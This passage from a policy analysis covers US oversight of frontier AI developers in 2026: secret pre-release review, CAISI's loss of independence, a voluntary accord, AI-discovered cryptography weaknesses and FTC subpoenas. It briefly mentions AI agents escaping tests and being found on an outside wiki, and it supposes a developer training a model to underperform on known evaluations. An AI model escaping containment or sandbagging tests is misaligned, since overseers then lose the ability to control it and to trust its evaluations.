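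The Washington Post reported the same day that the CIA had begun using a new internal unit to give leading American AI companies secret intelligence on China's AI work. The companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026). The Post could not independently determine which companies were taking part or how much they were learning. The CIA declined to comment.

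These briefings are meant to help American firms keep their lead over China, whereas the June task was to protect American technology. The Post, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), said that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving companies foreign trade secrets for competitive advantage. American officials defended the change by pointing to China's use of spies to obtain technology for its own companies.

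A warning that a Chinese service is trying to recruit an engineer helps a company defend itself, but details of how a Chinese lab trains its models would help it compete. Sharing such details would give the firms the CIA chose an advantage over smaller American rivals, and would weaken American complaints about Chinese industrial espionage. The memorandum's instruction to develop partnerships does not cover the CIA, and neither the CIA nor the NSA has publicly named an office that a developer left out of the briefings could call.

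## August to December 2026: an unpublished framework and a weakened contact office

Under Executive Order 14409, three agencies had to develop a voluntary framework for how developers would show new models to the government. They finished it in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release any information about it.

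Only the outline of the framework is public. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were responsible for it, and CAISI has a role in the testing, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Semafor reports that the government is asking frontier developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The order set a maximum of 30 days, so either the framework goes further than the order or Semafor has simplified the rule.

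Semafor noted that people familiar with the plans had told Politico the vetting would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. That would spare small companies a review they could hardly afford. But developers keep making cheap models that match the best models of the year before, so a cheap model released in 2027 might be as good at hacking as Mythos was in April 2026.

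The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have seen it too, but nobody has said so publicly. The heise online article *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls the participating companies "voluntold". Because the framework is unpublished, developers outside the discussions don't know what they would be agreeing to.

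### The argument over secrecy

The order already classifies the tests for covered models. A Semafor columnist, rather than the White House, has made the fullest public argument for keeping the rest of the framework secret. He thinks its real purpose is to let the government learn early what new models can do. That could help with both cyber attack and cyber defence, work a government would want to keep private anyway. He also suspects there is little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If he is right, publishing the framework would do the government little harm.

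The argument for hiding the tests themselves is stronger. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which abilities worry American agencies. These risks don't justify hiding a deadline, an appeals process or the name of the office that answers questions.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review frontier models before release and keep some technical details secret. She points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. Officials published the limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, but kept the methods for assessing products classified.

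De Mooy would judge the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

- What makes a model "covered"?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the government tell the public, and when?

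The second is the most pressing for a company planning a launch. Suppose a developer submits a model for a 30-day review on 1 September, the testers find a weakness, and the developer supplies a repaired version on 20 September. If the clock keeps running, the review ends on 1 October. If the repair restarts the clock, the review ends on 20 October, and another repair would push it into November. De Mooy wants a maximum period after which the developer may release the model, unless officials invoke a specific law and give their reasons. OpenAI had asked for a similar rule in its proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations.

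Early access affects competition outside the AI industry. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and found no published criteria for approval. A bank whose rival is on the list can't find out how to qualify for the same model. Customers also need to know how much warning they would get if the government stopped a model they already used, since users of Fable 5 got almost none in June.

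De Mooy wrote on 5 August, just as the framework was due, so the finished text may answer some of her questions. OpenAI and Anthropic may know the answers. If so, the secrecy would be harder on everyone else, because only the companies with the most liaison staff in Washington would know the rules.

There may also be more decisions than outsiders realise. VandeHei reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than is publicly known and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them. He may have meant only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If he meant others too, developers preparing their own launches have had no chance to learn from those cases.

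### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, which gave outsiders an idea of what government testers looked for. Within days of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, that CAISI had become a trusted resource for the leading developers, and that its published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The last argument suited this administration,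 whose Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of examining adversaries' AI.

A senator had to learn from a newspaper what a public agency had been told to do, which supports De Mooy's complaint about Congress. Two bills she describes would help. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

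Publication did not end immediately. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the instruction may have taken time to have an effect. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

CAISI can still send a company its own test results in private, so the halt may not have damaged its work as a contact. But a published evaluation gives a company an outside assessment to show customers, and it shows other developers what they may have to fix. It also lets outsiders judge how good the testers are. In May, CAISI could point to more than 40 evaluations, a few of them public. It has a small budget and no permanent head, so it needs that kind of evidence when it asks Congress for money.

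### Who is in charge of CAISI

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July after about three months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, became acting director while still running NIST. ABC News reported that other staff had also left and that CAISI's budget was about an eighth of UK AISI's.

The office changed its name to CAISSI some time between mid-June, when it was preparing to assess GLM-5.2 under the old name, and 12 October, when Reuters used the new one. The extra S comes from Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

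The more important news on 12 October was that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary of a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and to Sean Cairncross at ONCD. A White House official said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

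A senior Commerce official told The Information that Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around April, when White House officials objected to Burns. If the official is right, the two men already had a say in CAISI when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. That would also explain why Budd addressed his letter to them and only copied it to Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI.

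On 8 November the Associated Press reported a similar arrangement, in the story that ABC News carried. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which they did not name. This is probably the same change, although The Information described a planned move to two offices rather than an informal link to one. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but said in a statement that Trump had established a task force on AI and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

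Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both sides may be right, but the critics' worry is incomplete. A White House might want softer findings for companies it likes, but it might also want harsher ones for a developer it is quarreling with. CAISI never had much protection from either pressure, because no law established it and a commerce secretary could always have intervened. The new arrangement adds officials who are also deciding which models the public may have. Because the link is informal, companies also may not know whether a CAISI tester who calls their safeguards adequate can speak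 for the White House.

On its website, NIST still calls CAISI the industry's primary contact for testing. CAISI formally keeps that role because Lutnick never withdrew the designation, and companies still bring it information, as the cryptography case shows. But they can no longer assume, if they ever could, that its answer is final.

### The accord and Clayton's task force

The administration made two other arrangements with the companies that autumn. One was a voluntary accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article does not list Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, as a signer.

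The accord sets out four steps. Among other things, the companies are to have robust internal controls and an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board reviews what the internal and external auditors find. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei said discussions about how to deal with the risks were still under way.

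An auditor can examine more of a company than CAISI does when it tests a model. But the auditors report to the board, so officials might not see an unfavorable audit unless the company shares it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". By 8 November the administration had not said how it would check what the companies were doing.

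On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force is to coordinate the federal effort and reach out to AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

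The members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who had negotiated with Amodei over the military use of Claude; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that JD Vance and Scott Bessent are also members.

This group has the authority that CAISI and ONCD lacked. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he can do more than ask the NSA for an answer. A company with a dispute between departments now has someone senior to take it to. It would still need another contact for everyday business, because a group that includes the vice president will not handle routine technical matters such as discussing a failed test with an engineer. In his announcement, as the Associated Press reported it, Trump did not say who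 would take the companies' calls.

### The cryptography warnings

From the summer on, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than they had expected on the mathematical problems behind the encryption that protects bank transfers and messages. Nobody can solve these problems in a useful amount of time. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

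The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether all the companies agreed to pause.

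The public learned of all this in just over a week.

| Date | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards; outside cryptographers called it impractical |
| 2 December | NSA | Discoveries by AI companies were "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and ONCD | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
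| 3 December | The New York Times | The NSA had asked for a pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, then Clayton | The weaknesses were real but not an immediate danger, and the companies were working with the government |
| 8 December | NSA | It was not slowing AI down |

The NSA had signed both government notices of 2 December, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The notices can both be true, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, and that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Months of official silence had added to the confusion, and rumours were already circulating online that Anthropic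 had broken RSA, one of the most widely used ciphers.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses do not affect post-quantum cryptography, the new standards NIST has chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

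They did not say whether the NSA had asked them to pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping with new attacks. They also defended the research as good practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads like a polite refusal of a full pause, though the companies could have written the same words after agreeing to a partial one. The NSA disputed the reports three days later, but its response did not settle the matter (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

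### What the NSA did with the warning

Goldwasser's argument is strong if other laboratories can reach the same results independently. If banks need two years to replace their encryption and a Chinese laboratory is six months behind, an American pause would still leave the banks exposed for 18 months. A pause helps more if the Chinese laboratory's quickest route is to steal the American work, as some officials reportedly feared. Better security at OpenAI and Anthropic would also address that fear, and would let defenders keep finding weaknesses.

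The NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, could have kept the companies' discovery to itself. Instead it issued its warning sooner than the companies expected and followed it with specific advice, which all three welcomed, according to VandeHei. This is good evidence that the agency took its defensive job seriously here. It doesn't rule out that the NSA has kept some of the findings for its own use, since neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. Without those names, a bank trying to act quickly on the warning may not know which systems to replace first.

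The companies reported a serious discovery early, to officials who understood it, and both sides kept it secret for months. This was much better than the handling of Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June. It was also fairly easy for the companies to be honest about the mathematics, because reporting weaknesses that had always existed did not mean admitting fault, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the same encryption as everyone else.

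CAISI played a small part in the case. It heard the companies' reports along with the NSA, but the NSA reportedly asked for the pause, and Clayton spoke for the administration on 5 December. The NSA issued one of the government's two notices on 2 December alone and the other with CISA and ONCD. NIST, which houses CAISI and is responsible for the new encryption standards, signed neither. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. He may underrate CAISI, whose testers had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, but an office with a budget of $10 million a year could not have managed this crisis alone.

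The message was much clearer once the companies and the White House had agreed on it. The statements of 5 December supported each other, and a US official told Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food". The administration could have prepared such a message in October.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

Companies have more to lose from being candid about their own mistakes. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had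 received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. A company that promises customers a safeguard and then fails to provide it may have deceived them, so voluntary commitments carry more legal weight than they seem to. For example, Anthropic promised in July to report significant jailbreaks promptly to the government. If it reported one late, the FTC might ask whether the promise had misled its customers.

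The commission is also asking for the same kind of material that companies volunteer to testers. After an agent escapes from a test, an engineer might send CAISI an early explanation that turns out to be wrong. If the company later gives customers a different explanation, an investigator could compare the two. Lawyers who have seen that happen will want to check every message to CAISI, and a repair like the one OpenAI made in one business day in 2025 could wait longer than that for approval.

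But refusing to talk to CAISI would not protect the company's records, because the FTC can demand them directly. An incident may also come out anyway, as OpenAI's did when outside researchers found its agents on a German wiki. A company that had already told the government would then look better than one that hadn't. Subpoenas are therefore more likely to make companies write less and check more than to stop them from reporting serious incidents.

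The cryptography case is mildly reassuring because the companies kept cooperating with the government while the FTC was investigating them, but the case was not about their own conduct. A fairer test of their cooperation would be another escaped agent that the company discovered first and that outsiders were unlikely to learn about.

Ferguson's membership of Clayton's task force makes matters worse, because his commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, which the task force is supposed to reach out to. A company could reasonably ask whether what it tells Clayton's staff will reach the investigators. The firewall Hersman proposed for threat reports would deal with this, but the administration has not announced one for the task force. It would be simpler for Ferguson to stay out of meetings about companies under investigation, and he could start immediately.

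### The new Congress

In January the companies will also face a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts hearings, document requests and subpoenas about both the administration's AI policy and the companies' safety practices. WilmerHale sells help with such inquiries and has some reason to expect many of them, but the questions it lists have been open for months:

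- how CAISI's mission has changed since its two renamings, and what its changes of leaders and staff have done to its capacity and independence
- how the Pentagon's relations with frontier developers have affected its purchasing
- what has become of CISA's planned centre for sharing information about AI threats, and how far staff cuts have weakened the agency
- how the companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards
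- what financial ties the companies have to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

Congress could do a lot to improve the companies' contacts with the government. A committee could read the August framework in a classified session and press the administration to publish the parts that don't need to be secret, such as the deadlines and the right of appeal. It could ask Kratsios and Cairncross what they do at CAISI. Congress could also give CAISI a budget and a legal basis, so that companies would know the office would outlast the next change of director. Budd's letter suggests that some Republicans would support at least the return of CAISI's public reports.

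The immediate effect is likely to be less candour from companies. WilmerHale advises them to spend the weeks before January reviewing their past dealings with the government and their rules on keeping documents. It also advises them to be careful about making voluntary commitments, and to check that what they promise is consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is sensible, but CAISI's agreements, the August framework and the September accord all depend on companies volunteering.

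A company's liaison might email CAISI in December to say that a model still has a weakness the engineers hope to fix before launch. If a committee obtained the email and a member read it aloud at a hearing in February, the liaison would probably telephone next time. The testers would still hear about the weakness, but there would be no written record of what the company or the officials said. The lack of a written record was already a problem in June, in the dispute over whether officials had approved the launch of Fable 5.
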